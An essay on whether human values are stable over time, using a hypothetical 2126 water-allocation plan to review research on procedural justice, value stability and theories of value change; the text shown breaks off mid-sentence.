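# Whether Human Values Are Stable Over Time, and What Present Evidence Shows About What Future People Will Care About

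## What it means to project present values onto future people

Projecting present values onto future people means using evidence about people today to infer what later people will value. Values have varied across centuries and societies. Psychologists measure how long a person's values last over a lifetime, sociologists track how values shift between generations, and philosophers ask what anyone owes to people whose values may differ from their own. The case considered here is fairness in decision-making. Many people today care about who makes a decision and how, as well as about its outcome, and it is an open question how far anyone can attribute the same concern to people who do not yet exist.

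Suppose a government draws up a plan for sharing out a region's water in 2126. The residents then will have clean water, low bills and no shortages, but a fixed formula will settle every allocation, and no resident will be able to vote on it, appeal against it or change it. A polling firm describes the plan to a sample of adults today, and 70% object. Does it follow that the people of 2126 will object?

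The question combines a prediction, a moral claim and a claim about influence. The prediction is that the people of 2126 will object. The moral claim is that their objection would count, giving the government some reason to let them have a say even if the results were worse. The claim about influence is that someone could lead them not to object, for instance through schooling that presents the formula as the natural way to share water. Any of these can be true while the others are false. The people of 2126 might object out of a prejudice that deserves no weight. They might also be content with a plan that wrongs them, having adjusted their wishes to the options they were left with (philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences).

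In *Axiological Futurism*, a paper on the study of future values, the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes the descriptive question of how human values will change from the normative question of how they should change. *Future of Values*, a University of Turku commentary on Danaher's paper, points out that present choices shape future values along with everything else about the future, so nobody can first find out what later people will want and then steer towards it. This influence makes the two questions hard to keep apart. At worst, a society could steer into a moral catastrophe and, by the same steps, into a set of values that makes the catastrophe look perfect. If a government defends the water plan on the ground that the residents of 2126 won't mind, their acceptance may itself be an effect of the plan.

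### Values, preferences and attitudes

A value is a general and lasting view of what matters, such as fairness or security. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), whose theory is the most widely used framework in this research, describes values as desirable goals that motivate action and serve as standards for judging policies, people and events. Each person ranks values by importance. Values apply across situations, whereas attitudes are usually about something specific, such as one plan or one politician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y", where A may be a person or a group.

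One respondent to the water survey can have a value, a preference and an attitude at once. She values fairness, prefers the plan with a vote to the same plan without one, and has a hostile attitude to the plan as described. If she came to think that a formula treats people more evenly than a vote does, her attitude would reverse, but she would still value fairness. Another respondent might object for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as doubt about the promised results or distrust of the government.

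The 70% is therefore a count of attitudes, and inferring a value from them requires further evidence. According to the European Social Survey (2023), survey researchers make little distinction between values and attitudes in practice, and usually measure values with attitude questions about topics such as religion, politics and work. Even questionnaires designed to measure values don't directly measure the concern in the example. Fairness is not one of Schwartz's ten basic values. The closest are probably universalism, which covers concern for everyone's welfare, and self-direction, which covers independence of thought and action. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) measured universalism by averaging people's ratings of "a world at peace", "freedom" and "equality", but a person could rate all three highly and still not care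 much who allocates the water.

The example is meant to isolate a process preference, which is a preference about how a decision is reached, or who reaches it, rather than about the result. The economist Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued that preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who chooses. Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, described the contrast as one between the "what" and the "how". Their main illustration is a 1993 study of real litigants in arbitration, who could accept the court-ordered award or reject it and go to trial. The size of the award relative to the original demand affected whether they accepted, but whether they thought the arbitration was fair had a much larger effect. The fairness of a process, as judged by the people it affects, is called procedural justice.

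Frey and his co-authors concede that anyone can define "outcome" widely enough to include everything people value, which would make a fair process one more outcome, as an economist might argue. But in practice economists mean something narrower, often money, so treating process as a separate category captures something their models leave out. The water plan example also needs a narrow definition, in which "good results" means water, bills and supply. If having a say counted as a result, the plan would not have good results, and the question about it would not arise.

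### General concerns and specific conceptions

People can share a value and disagree about what it requires. Danaher notes that a society may stay committed to an abstract value, such as justice, while changing its concrete account of that value, for example to include progressive taxation. The best-known version of this distinction comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. *Re-engineering contested concepts* (Brun, 2022) sets out his account in detail. Rawls held that rival theorists share a concept of justice, according to which institutions are just when they draw no arbitrary distinctions between people in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. A conception of justice then specifies which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. From here on, "general concern" refers to the abstract value, and "specific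 conception" refers to an account of what it requires.

Greek politics in the fourth century BC shows that a general concern can last while people's conception of it changes. In a passage of the *Politics* that SparkNotes reprints, Aristotle observed that all men hold to some kind of justice but understand it imperfectly. They think justice is equality, which is true only for equals, and also that it is inequality, which is true only for unequals. The democrats he describes wanted equality "according to number", with the poor having no larger share of power than the rich and everyone governing equally. If someone still held an office for life, they had it filled by lot instead of by vote. An Athenian who projected the general concern for an equal say onto the twenty-first century would have been roughly right. If he had projected his own conception of it, he would have been wrong about the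 method, since modern democracies mostly elect, and about who gets a say. Danaher recalls that for a very long time most societies ranked slaves and women morally below adult men with property.

In Switzerland, an all-male electorate refused women the federal vote on 1 February 1959 by 654,939 to 323,727, according to the Swiss Parliament. The Library of Congress' *50 Years of Women's Suffrage in Switzerland* (2021) records that 65.7% of the men who voted on 7 February 1971 said yes. Ferruccio Bolla, president of the upper chamber in 1971, spoke of "a belated act of justice and wisdom". The canton of Appenzell Inner-Rhoden kept women out of its own assembly until the Federal Supreme Court ruled against it in 1990. Most of the men who voted no in 1959 probably cared about the people having a say, since they were voting themselves, but had a narrow conception of who the people were. A forecaster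 who took their attitude as a guide to future Swiss opinion would have been wrong by 1971.

The distinction between a concept and conceptions of it is less clear than these cases suggest. Brun grants that it works well for voting rights, where people agree on what having a vote means and disagree about requirements of age, residence or competence. But he reports that disputes about freedom extend to the concept that the parties supposedly share. Some of Rawls's critics also rejected his definition of justice, in favour of the traditional formula of giving each their due. Brun's deeper objection is that theorists often arrive at the "shared" concept only while developing their own conception, which then shapes the concept. The philosopher W. B. Gallie had argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1955) that disputes over the proper use of some concepts are endless, because each use is open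 to challenge from another.

The general concern for fairness could last until 2126 even if the conception of it behind today's objection to the water plan does not. People might still value fairness but think it means using an impartial formula. Forecasters also face a trade-off in how specific to be. Predicting that people will care about some kind of fairness is fairly safe, but it gives almost no indication of whether they will object. A prediction that they will want a vote is more relevant to the plan and much easier to get wrong.

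### Three kinds of stability

A claim that values are "stable" can refer to a single person, the average of a population, or the way values relate to one another. For example, four people might rate the importance of having a say from 0 to 10 in 2026 and again in 2036. The table shows two possible sets of ratings.

| | 2026 | 2036, sequel A | 2036, sequel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 7 | 3 |
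| Ben | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Carla | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Dev | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 6 |

In sequel B, all four people have changed their minds, but the average is the same, so a pollster would report no change. In sequel A, the average has dropped by a third, which is a mean-level change, but the four people remain in exactly the same order. Psychologists call this rank-order stability, and a researcher who reported only this measure would describe the value as perfectly stable.

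Real panel studies show the same divergence in milder form. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times over eight years. Rank-order correlations, where 1 would mean that the order of people on a value did not change, averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Over the eight years, conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and power became more important on average, and achievement became less important.

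Stability within a person can also mean that someone keeps the same ranking among their own values. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years and measured both this and rank-order stability, which compares people with each other on one value at a time. The correlation between a person's own rankings in 2008 and 2020 averaged 0.61, though for a quarter of people it was below 0.47. The rank-order correlation averaged 0.44, so the same people's values look more or less stable depending on which measure one quotes. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that values of high personal importance are generally much more stable than those of low importance, and a figure of 70% alone does not show how highly anyone ranks fairness.

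Structure is the pattern of conflict and agreement among values. Schwartz arranges his ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and concern for others is opposite the pursuit of one's own success. This pattern can hold while priorities change. *The Stability and Change of Value Structure and Priorities in Childhood* covers 801 children, aged 7 to 11 at the start, who reported their values three times at yearly intervals. The circle stayed the same, while the average importance of conservation fell and that of openness to change rose. Change also seems to follow the circle. In the four longitudinal studies of *The Structure of Value Change*, conflicting values moved in opposite directions and compatible ones moved together.

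These kinds of stability differ greatly in how much they help predict the values of people in 2126. The youngest adult in today's survey would be 118 by then. Even if no individual's values ever changed, the population's average could still shift as older people die and younger ones take their place (cohort replacement). If the structure of values lasts, a forecaster could expect people in 2126 to still feel a pull between independence and order, but could not infer which way most of them will lean. The prediction about the water plan requires the average across generations to be stable, or at least to follow a known trend, and a panel that follows the same individuals cannot establish that alone.

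### The projection argument and its missing premise

Written out in full, the inference from the survey to the prediction has four steps.

1. Most people now object to a plan that gives good results without a say.
2. Something about them or their circumstances produces that objection.
3. Whatever produces it now will still operate in 2126, and will still lead people to object to such a plan.
4. So most people in 2126 will object.

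The survey supports step 1, and step 2 is hardly controversial. Step 3 usually goes unstated, and no improvement to the survey can establish it. A larger sample, or a result of 95% instead of 70%, would be stronger evidence of what people think today, but it would not show why they think it.

Several causes could explain the 70% figure. Frey and colleagues trace the value of fair procedures to innate psychological needs for autonomy, connection with others and competence. If they are right, step 3 is plausible as long as human psychology stays roughly the same, although people might meet their need for autonomy outside water policy. If people instead object because they grew up with elections and learned to expect a vote, step 3 depends on whether such institutions survive and continue to instill that expectation. People may also object because they distrust the present government, in which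 case a decade of competent administration might end the objection.

Danaher observes that studies of long-term risk often allow for great technological change but assume little change in values, as step 3 does. If step 3 is false, the survey is no longer evidence about the people of 2126 and does not support the prediction that they will object. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that they will not object, since they may do so for reasons that nobody has today.

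People respond to the argument in four ways. Some think concern for fair process is a lasting human trait, so step 3 is true at least of the general concern. Others think values change in predictable directions, so a forecaster should project the trend rather than assume values will stay at their present level. Sceptics reply that nobody can infer distant values from present ones, because the causes of people's values will change in unforeseeable ways over a century. A fourth group argues that duties to the people of 2126, including any duty to give them a say, do not depend on predicting what they will value.

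## The view that concern for fair process is a lasting human trait

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge the procedures others use to make decisions about them. Their results are most of the case that people in 2126 will still care about fair process. If this concern comes from something all human societies share, such as dependence on a group whose members could cheat or exclude one another, it could outlast a century of change in laws and schooling, as step 3 of the projection argument requires.

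Concern for fair process can be strong enough to upset official plans. In the 1980s New Jersey required people with car-accident claims of up to $15,000 to attend a short, non-binding arbitration hearing, which officials expected to relieve the courts. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of procedural justice research, reports that cases took longer instead. Few would have reached trial without the hearings, which mostly replaced private settlements. These fell from 92% to 45% of cases. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or keeping costs down.

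### What people count as a fair process

The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, whose book *Procedural Justice: A Psychological Analysis* appeared in 1975, began this research by separating two kinds of control. Process control is control over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears, and decision control is control over the decision itself. People who bargain with each other keep both. In an adversarial trial the parties present their own cases and someone else decides, while in a purely inquisitorial system an official gathers the evidence and decides.

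Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine various conflicts and ways of resolving them, described without words such as "lawyer" and "judge". A strong majority picked the adversarial procedure as the fairest. According to *Procedural Justice*, Bobocel and Gosse's (2015) history of the field, one of the pair's most significant findings was that disputants wanted to present their own evidence even when they had no control over the verdict. Later researchers called this kind of input "voice" and have repeatedly found that it makes people more willing to accept outcomes they dislike.

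The water plan gives residents neither kind of control. A government could give them process control alone, for example by hearing their arguments each year before officials apply the formula. If Thibaut and Walker are right, that would remove part of the objection.

People might look for more than voice in a procedure. In 1980 Gerald Leventhal, a social psychologist who studied how groups allocate resources, proposed six criteria for a fair procedure. Bobocel and Gosse point out that his list was mostly speculation, but researchers could test it. Tyler (1988) did so in *What Is Procedural Justice?*. He surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in the spring of 1984 and analysed the answers of 652 who had recent experience of the police or courts. Nearly half had called the police for help, and the rest had been to court or been stopped by an officer. He asked how fair the procedure had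 been and whether it met each criterion, then calculated how much each criterion counted towards perceived fairness with the others held constant. The table gives these weights, where 0 means no independent effect, and applies the criteria to the water plan.

| Criterion | Leventhal's meaning | Weight in Chicago, 1984 | The water formula in 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same treatment across people and over time | 0.04 (not significant) | Meets it |
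| Bias suppression | No self-interest or prejudice | 0.30 for effort to be fair, 0.23 for honesty, 0.07 for lack of bias | Meets it, if the designers were impartial |
| Accuracy | Good information behind the decision | 0.17 | Depends on the data |
| Correctability | A way to reverse wrong decisions | 0.14 | Fails it |
| Representation | Attention to the concerns of everyone affected | 0.17 | Fails it |
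| Ethicality | Agreement with the moral values people accept | 0.21 | Depends on the values of 2126 |

Together the criteria accounted for 69% of the variation in people's judgements of fairness. Consistency, the formula's chief merit, carried almost no weight, although it had ranked first in four earlier studies. Tyler suggests that this is because most of his respondents were not in a dispute with anyone. Water allocation does set users against one another, so consistency might matter more there. The effort officials made to be fair carried the most weight, and judging that effort means judging motives. This criterion would be hard to apply to the formula in 2126, because a formula has no motives and the people who wrote it will be dead.

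Ethicality is an odd item on Leventhal's list because it has no fixed content. A procedure meets this criterion if it agrees with whatever moral values the individual accepts, so people in 2126 could apply it to the same procedure and reach the opposite verdict from people today.

Tyler also checked whether different people use different criteria. Across eight personal characteristics, including age, race, education and income, he found no more differences than chance would produce (5 of 64 comparisons). Differences between situations were much more common (16 of 48). People in disputes, for instance, gave more weight to having their say. This suggests that replacing one generation with another may matter less than changing how people deal with authority. Both changes would occur under the water plan.

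His data are correlational, as he acknowledges, and people who were pleased with the result may have remembered the whole encounter more kindly. But once he controlled for judgements of fairness, how well people had done compared with what they expected or what others got explained only about 1% of the variation in their satisfaction and their views of the authorities. Judgements of fairness explained a further 24% after he controlled for how well people had done.

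### Control or standing

Thibaut, Walker and Leventhal held the instrumental view that people want fair procedures because such procedures make fair results more likely. Litigants who let a judge decide the verdict can still influence it through the evidence they present. If this is the whole explanation, concern for process depends on doubt about results. Residents who had received clean, cheap water under the same formula for decades would have little to gain from a hearing, and their interest in one could fade.

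Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a relational explanation in 1988. People need groups, but a group can neglect, exploit or expel them, so they look for signs of where they stand. An official who listens to someone and treats her politely gives her evidence that she is a full member. Lind and Tyler came to emphasise three such signs: neutrality (the decision rests on the facts), trust in the authority's good intentions, and status recognition (treatment with dignity and respect). A reliable water supply provides none of these directly, so on this account concern for fair process should survive even if results are certain.

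An experiment that Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published in 1990 comes close to separating the two explanations. As MacCoun describes it, the experimenter set students' workload for a task. One group had no chance to comment. A second group commented on a tentative, demanding schedule, which the experimenter then brought closer to what they wanted. The experimenter told a third group that the schedule was final but that he would welcome their views, and he repeated his decision after hearing them. The third group still rated the procedure as fairer than the first group did, which the instrumental account cannot easily explain because their comments could not change the schedule. The second group gave the highest fairness ratings, which may reflect their influence, their lighter workload or both.

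The relational account supports a weaker prediction about 2126 than it first appears to. Refusing someone a hearing clearly signals low standing when other people get one. Under the water plan nobody gets a hearing, so the lack of one doesn't single anyone out, and residents might find signs of respect elsewhere.

In later work, Lind and the psychologist Kees van den Bos argue that people use process as evidence of an authority's motives when they lack better evidence. In their laboratory studies, voice mattered less, though it rarely stopped mattering altogether, when participants already knew whether the authority was trustworthy or what other people had received. MacCoun thinks that here, as in the relational account, people use process to judge their relationship to the group. If he is right, both explanations imply that people care about process as a means to something else, and the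 residents of 2126 might have less need of it if their formula had a long public record.

### Valuing a say for its own sake

Economists have tried to find out whether people value process apart from its outcomes. Frey and colleagues define procedural utility as the well-being people gain from living and acting under institutionalised processes. *Beyond outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2005) divides it by source: the institutions that make decisions, activities that people like or dislike in themselves, and treatment by other people. The water plan would remove whatever satisfaction residents get from institutions that let them take part, but the water company could still treat them courteously.

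Frey and colleagues give the example of a shop that raises the price of snow shovels the morning after a snowstorm. In a 1986 study by Daniel Kahneman and others, 82% of respondents called this unfair, and later surveys in Switzerland, Germany and Russia found similar reactions to price rises during shortages. Frey and his co-authors think the customers feel exploited and resent losing equal standing with the seller. People may instead simply dislike the result, that shovels go to those who can pay more. If Frey and his co-authors are right, though, the case is relevant to the water plan, because people objected to a market price even though it is an impersonal rule that applies to every buyer alike.

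In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014) used real money because survey answers have no financial consequences for respondents. Participants could keep the right to make a decision that affected their pay or hand it to someone else. The researchers found the terms on which each person was indifferent between keeping the right and handing it over. They then measured separately how much the person valued the gambles those two options amounted to, with no decision attached. A large majority had been willing to accept a gamble they valued less in order to keep the right to decide.

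The experiment is good evidence that people value control beyond its results, but its participants had complete control over a decision. A resident with one vote among millions on the water plan would have almost none, so her reason for wanting the vote probably has more to do with standing than with control.

### Evidence across cultures

If concern for fair process were only an American habit, it would be a poor guide to what people elsewhere will care about in the future. *Procedural Context and Culture* (Lind, Tyler and Huo, 1997) tested the relational account in four places. In the first study, 729 students in Berkeley, Osnabrück and Hong Kong each recalled a recent dispute and rated how it had gone. Those who felt they had had a say also tended to judge the process fairer, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlation fell to 0.10 once the researchers controlled for neutrality, trust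 and status recognition, as one would expect if people value having a say for what it signals. The weight of these three factors did not differ significantly between the three places.

In the second study, 345 students in Berkeley and at Tohoku University in Japan rated persuasion, negotiation, mediation and arbitration as ways of settling an imaginary quarrel over money or an insult. One cultural difference was that status recognition correlated with fairness at 0.66 among the Americans but only 0.35 among the Japanese.

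Lind and colleagues gave their participants Schwartz's value questionnaire to check whether the students simply shared one international culture. The national groups differed on all ten of his values in the first study and on eight in the second, so people with quite different priorities were using much the same signs to decide whether a process was fair. However, the researchers warn against putting too much confidence in a failure to find differences in how the groups judged fairness. Most of the disputes in the first study were also private ones that the students had handled by persuasion or negotiation, with no authority involved, so they reveal little about how people judge a government.

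Cultures differ more in which procedures they prefer. MacCoun notes that people in European countries with inquisitorial courts also tend to favour the adversarial model, while in Asian countries support is split between that model and mediation. He sees no particular reason to think the preference for adversarial procedures is universal. Having a say also has stronger effects where people are less willing to accept aloof or arrogant behaviour from the powerful, an attitude more common in the United States and Germany than in China or Mexico.

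Even the questions in the 1997 study did not work equally well everywhere. The study meant neutrality to include bringing the issues into the open. American and German students' answers about openness were closely related to their answers about getting the facts right, but the two were only weakly related in Hong Kong and Japan, and Lind and colleagues dropped the question about openness. They suggest that people who prefer to handle disputes indirectly may not see open argument as a way to reach an accurate decision.

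Defenders of the lasting-trait view can reply that these are disagreements about means. MacCoun cites one study in which voice and impartiality had similar effects in seven countries, and another in which procedural justice had similar effects on employees in the United States and Bangladesh. The reply is reasonable, but it defends only the claim that a general concern for fair process lasts. It concedes that specific ideas of what makes a process fair, such as those measured by an opinion poll about voting on water, may not.

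Nearly all of this research dates from after 1970, and most of it comes from industrial societies with courts, schools and mass media. Concern for fair process could therefore be common only among people who live under such institutions. Researchers cannot survey people from past centuries, but they can study living people who have had little direct experience of courts or elections.

### Evidence from children

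Dunham, Durkin and Tyler (2018), in *The Development of a Preference for Procedural Justice for Self and Others*, tested 108 children aged 4 to 8. Each child decided what to do with a spare sticker when two people already had one each. The child could always flip a two-coloured coin to decide who got it. The alternative was either to throw the sticker away, which kept things equal, or to give it to one particular person, who in some rounds was the child. Children kept any stickers they won.

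When both recipients were strangers, children of all ages almost never handed the sticker to one of them if they could flip a coin to decide. When children could take the sticker for themselves, self-interest made some less willing to flip the coin. The older half, who were about seven and a half on average, chose the coin 83% of the time. The younger half, who were not quite six on average, chose it 60% of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. The older children showed no clear preference between flipping the coin and throwing the sticker away, which weakens the paper's broader claim that children prefer fair procedures to equal outcomes. The sample was also narrow, since the children attended private religious schools in Pennsylvania and only five of those recruited were four years old.

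Other experiments had mixed results. Shaw and Olson (2014) found in *Fairness as partiality aversion* that children aged 5 to 8 preferred a wheel that gave two recipients equal chances over one that favoured either recipient. But when Qiu, Yu and colleagues let children spin for their own rewards, the 4- and 6-year-olds preferred an unfair wheel that benefited them. *Procedural (in)justice in children* reports that 6- to 8-year-olds chose procedures that favoured their own group, slightly more so in private. Children seem to recognise impartial procedures early, but only later and less reliably accept them when a biased procedure would benefit them.

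These results are also hard to use against the water plan because the coin, though impartial, gives nobody in these games a way to argue with it, appeal against it or vote to replace it. A child who finds the coin fair might find a fixed water formula fair for the same reason. There is less evidence on whether children care about having a say. Grocke (2018) observes that procedural justice has attracted less research than fair shares. MacCoun mentions a 1984 study in which American first graders disapproved of a mother who punished her child for a broken vase without first asking a witness. Their disapproval is closer to a demand for a hearing, though they may mainly have wanted her to find out who broke the vase.

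### The evolutionary argument

Some psychologists explain these early preferences by the way humans evolved to cooperate. Engelmann and Tomasello (2019) start with how animals that live in groups compete for resources, where the food goes to the quickest or the best fighter. Humans compete in these ways too, but they also collaborate, which in their theory creates a sense of equal respect between partners. Children then care more about the social meaning of a division than the size of their share, so they accept a smaller share if everyone had an equal chance.

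McAuliffe and her co-authors compare children with other species. Children will make sacrifices for fairness when they have less than others, when someone else has been unfair, and when they themselves have more. The last two reactions differ from what researchers observe in other animals, and they allow people to uphold fairness against their own interest. Researchers have long disputed whether such behaviour reflects strategy or a commitment to fairness. *Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026) argues that it reflects commitment.

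If natural selection produced the disposition to care about fair process, people in 2126 would be born with the same capacity for it as children today, because about four generations is far too short a time for evolution to remove a widespread trait. Their society could still influence how that capacity developed.

The main weakness of the argument is how much a society can shape the trait. Dunham and colleagues cite a study of children in seven societies, in which an aversion to getting less than others appeared consistently by middle childhood. An aversion to getting more came later, varied with culture and was absent in some places. But refusing an unfair advantage is one of the two reactions that are supposed to set humans apart. If people show this capacity only with the right upbringing, they might not show it in 2126.

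People also vary in whom they think should be treated fairly. A theory based on respect between partners does not imply that people will respect outsiders in the same way, and MacCoun reviews evidence that they often do not. In one study of conflicts between union members and their supervisors, fair procedures generally made workers more willing to accept decisions, except for those who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and only weakly with American society. There are much larger exceptions in history, since whatever disposition humans inherited was compatible with slavery and with the 1959 Swiss vote against women's suffrage.

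### When results matter more

The water plan would give everyone a good result, and good results may weaken concern for process the most, because people who gain from a decision have less reason to examine how it was made than people who lose. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 studies in 1996 and found, according to MacCoun, that fair procedures typically have their strongest effects when people are unhappy with the outcome, and that outcomes matter most when the procedure is unfair.

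The effect shrinks but may not disappear. Chicago's traffic court often dismissed tickets without a hearing, because the police officer had not appeared or because the judge thought a missed day's work was punishment enough. As Dunham and colleagues recount, Tyler found that many of these drivers went home unhappy even though they had in effect won. They had prepared to explain themselves, and nobody had listened. The drivers resemble the residents of 2126, with the important difference that the drivers had expected a hearing, while people who have grown up under the formula may not.

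Strong convictions about the right result can also override concern for fair process. The psychologist Linda Skitka found that when people had independent evidence of a defendant's innocence, they judged a conviction unfair even if the court had conducted the trial properly. In another of her studies, deeply held moral beliefs had more effect than procedural fairness on whether people accepted unwelcome rulings by the Supreme Court or a legislature. MacCoun doubts that convictions override process to any great extent, since litigants presumably feel strongly about their own cases and still respond to fair treatment. Still, if people in 2126 came to regard the water formula's result as a moral necessity, perhaps because it prevented deaths in a drought, they might regard a vote on it as a threat.

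Timing, however, may lead a present survey to understate how much future people will care about how they are treated. MacCoun reports that before people know the outcome of a dispute, they choose procedures by what they expect to gain from them, but afterwards they judge the same procedures by how well they were treated. Today's respondents are only imagining the plan that the people of 2126 will be living with. MacCoun adds that the later judgements may partly be rationalisation, since people like to feel at peace with what they cannot change.

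Concern for fair process also shows up more in people's attitudes than in their behaviour. In a large Californian survey by Tyler and Yuen Huo, trust in the authorities' motives (path coefficient 0.46) and fair treatment (0.32) predicted whether people accepted a decision far better than the fairness of the result did (0.09). All three only weakly predicted whether people said they had complied with it (0.12, 0.06 and 0.07). Tyler and Huo point out that fear of punishment can also make people comply. A majority in 2126 might therefore dislike the plan and still pay their water bills.

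### Whether fair treatment can pacify people

In the 1990 workload experiment, the students who spoke after the final decision felt fairly treated even though their comments could not change it. MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword, because the wish for voice and dignity that helps people cooperate also lets those in power manipulate them. He describes a settlement conference where the lawyers had agreed on terms but the plaintiff wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. After telling her story, she accepted the settlement.

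Critics have made the same point about whole institutions. The psychologist Ronald Cohen warned in 1985 that employers could win workers' loyalty by allowing them limited participation, without giving up anything that mattered. Craig Haney argued in *Let Them Eat Due Process* (1991) that Americans' preoccupation with correct procedure distracts them from large social inequalities. Some of these critics speak of "false consciousness", the Marxist term for a mistaken view of one's own situation that serves those in power.

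One reply is that many of the best-established findings come from disputes between two ordinary citizens, where neither side represents the system and a sense of fairness does not obviously protect anyone's power. Also, if fair process mainly reconciled disadvantaged groups to their position, one might expect them to be especially attached to it. The union study found the reverse among minority members who felt little connection to American society. MacCoun adds that psychologists often consider it healthy to adjust to what one cannot change. He proposes approaching the question empirically, by checking whether people's beliefs about a procedure match what it actually does.

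His criticism is consistent with the idea that the concern will last, since a concern that officials can exploit with an empty hearing must be fairly robust. But it also shows that people could have the concern without objecting to the plan. The government of 2126 could keep the formula exactly as it is and invite residents to comment on it every year, and the residents might feel that they had been treated fairly. An experiment with students cannot show whether they would still feel that way after thirty years of hearings that changed nothing.

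### What can be attributed to people in 2126

If this evidence is sound, most people in the future will probably mind signs that authorities are biased or regard them as lesser members, as long as they live in groups and depend on authorities they do not fully control. Concern for impartiality is the most likely to last, since both comparisons between countries and experiments with children support it. The case for a lasting desire to have a personal say is weaker, because adults in many countries value having one partly for what it signals, and how much they value it varies with culture.

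The evidence gives almost no support to more specific predictions, for example that people will want a vote, a hearing or a right of appeal. It therefore does not show whether most residents of 2126 would object to the water plan.

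## The view that values change in predictable directions

A forecaster in 1959 who knew which way Swiss opinion on women's suffrage was moving, and why, could have predicted later opinion better than one who relied on that year's vote.

Some social scientists think forecasters can often know what future people will care about, because values change for reasons that researchers can identify and build into a model. These social scientists don't expect the people of 2126 to share today's attitudes, so they change Step 3 of the projection argument. The forecaster now assumes that the causes of past change in values will keep operating, rather than that the causes of today's objection to the water plan will last. The two main proposed causes are growing material security, according to modernisation theorists, and the kinds of argument that people find persuasive, according to moral argument theorists.

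### Security and the demand for a say

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart based his version of modernisation theory on two hypotheses. According to the scarcity hypothesis, people give priority to what they need and lack. Someone who is short of food or afraid of violence puts income and order first. Once she has enough of both, she gives more weight to goals such as self-expression and influence over decisions. On its own, this hypothesis implies that people's priorities would shift back and forth as the economy grew and shrank.

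Under Inglehart's socialisation hypothesis, people form their basic values before adulthood and change them little afterwards, so a person's values reflect how secure she was as a child more than how secure she is now. Someone who grew up hungry in the 1930s may still put order and stable prices first in a comfortable old age, while her granddaughter takes both for granted. When a country becomes rich, its average values therefore change over decades, as people who grew up in comfort replace older generations.

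Inglehart's best-known measure of this change includes a process preference. Souza (2020), in *Testing Moral Argument Theory in a Developing Country*, reproduces the question, which asks people to choose the most important and second most important of four goals: public order, more say for people in what the government decides, stable prices and free speech. Inglehart classed people who chose order and prices as materialists, and those who chose more say and free speech as post-materialists. Because the question forces a choice, people who stop worrying about inflation have to pick something else, so more of them can choose "more say" without wanting it more than before.

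Christian Welzel, Inglehart's long-time co-author, extended the theory into a sequence he calls human empowerment. Wealth, education and security first give people the means to act on their own choices. People who have those means find freedom more useful and come to value it for themselves and for others. They then demand and use rights to take part in decisions. Welzel calls the values in the middle of this sequence emancipative, because they favour individual choice and tolerance over obedience to the group. His index of these values measures autonomy, equality, choice and voice. Voice covers free speech and having a say in government, at work and in the community.

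If the theory is right, the water plan's success could lead people to oppose it. Residents who grow up with clean water and low bills would take both for granted and want one of the few things they lacked, a say in how the water is shared. The instrumental account of procedural justice implies that decades of good results would instead leave people with little reason to want a hearing.

Each link in Welzel's sequence is open to question. In *Democracy without Democratic Values*, Teorell and Hadenius (2006) found that the evidence that emancipative values lead to democracy disappeared when they used what they considered a better measure of democracy, controlled for a broader index of modernisation, or replaced the compound index of values with its core component, the desire for liberty. They also found that emancipative values do not form a coherent set among individuals. If so, a population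 could become more tolerant of divorce without caring more about having a say in decisions.

Economists have proposed something similar to the scarcity hypothesis. *Morals as Luxury Goods and Political Polarization* (Enke, Polborn and Wu, 2022) models moral values as a luxury good, which voters weigh more heavily relative to material interests as their incomes rise. But the model includes both morally conservative and morally liberal voters. Prosperity might therefore lead people to act on their values more without making those values emancipative.

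The water plan also has a timing problem. The socialisation hypothesis gives forecasters some advance notice, since children growing up now will be adults for most of this century. But everyone aged between 18 and 90 in 2126 will be born between 2036 and 2108. Forecasters could use Inglehart's theory to predict these people's values, but they would first have to predict how secure their childhoods will be.

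### Why some opinions gain ground

Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, proposed a theory in 2015 that does not depend on economic growth. They start from moral foundations theory, which calls arguments about harm, fairness and liberty "individualising" because they concern what happens to individuals, and arguments about loyalty, authority and purity "binding" because they concern the group and its order. Surveys suggest that political liberals are moved mainly by individualising arguments, while conservatives give weight to both kinds. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (2023) describes individualising arguments as valued almost universally and reports that hardly anyone ranks binding arguments above them.

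People also broadly agree about which arguments fit which opinions. Supporters of same-sex marriage appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents mostly appeal to authority and purity. The researchers say an opinion has an "argument advantage" if it is easier to defend with individualising arguments than its opposite is.

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set out a simple model of what follows. Suppose that half of all liberals and half of all conservatives hold the advantaged opinion, and that 1,000 liberals on each side hear the opposing case. If 100 of them switch to the advantaged opinion, perhaps only 50 switch away from it, for a net gain of 50. Among conservatives 100 switch in each direction, so nothing changes at first. But the advantaged opinion is now more common, and conservatives hear it more often in the next round. At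 each step the share of conservatives who hold it grows by

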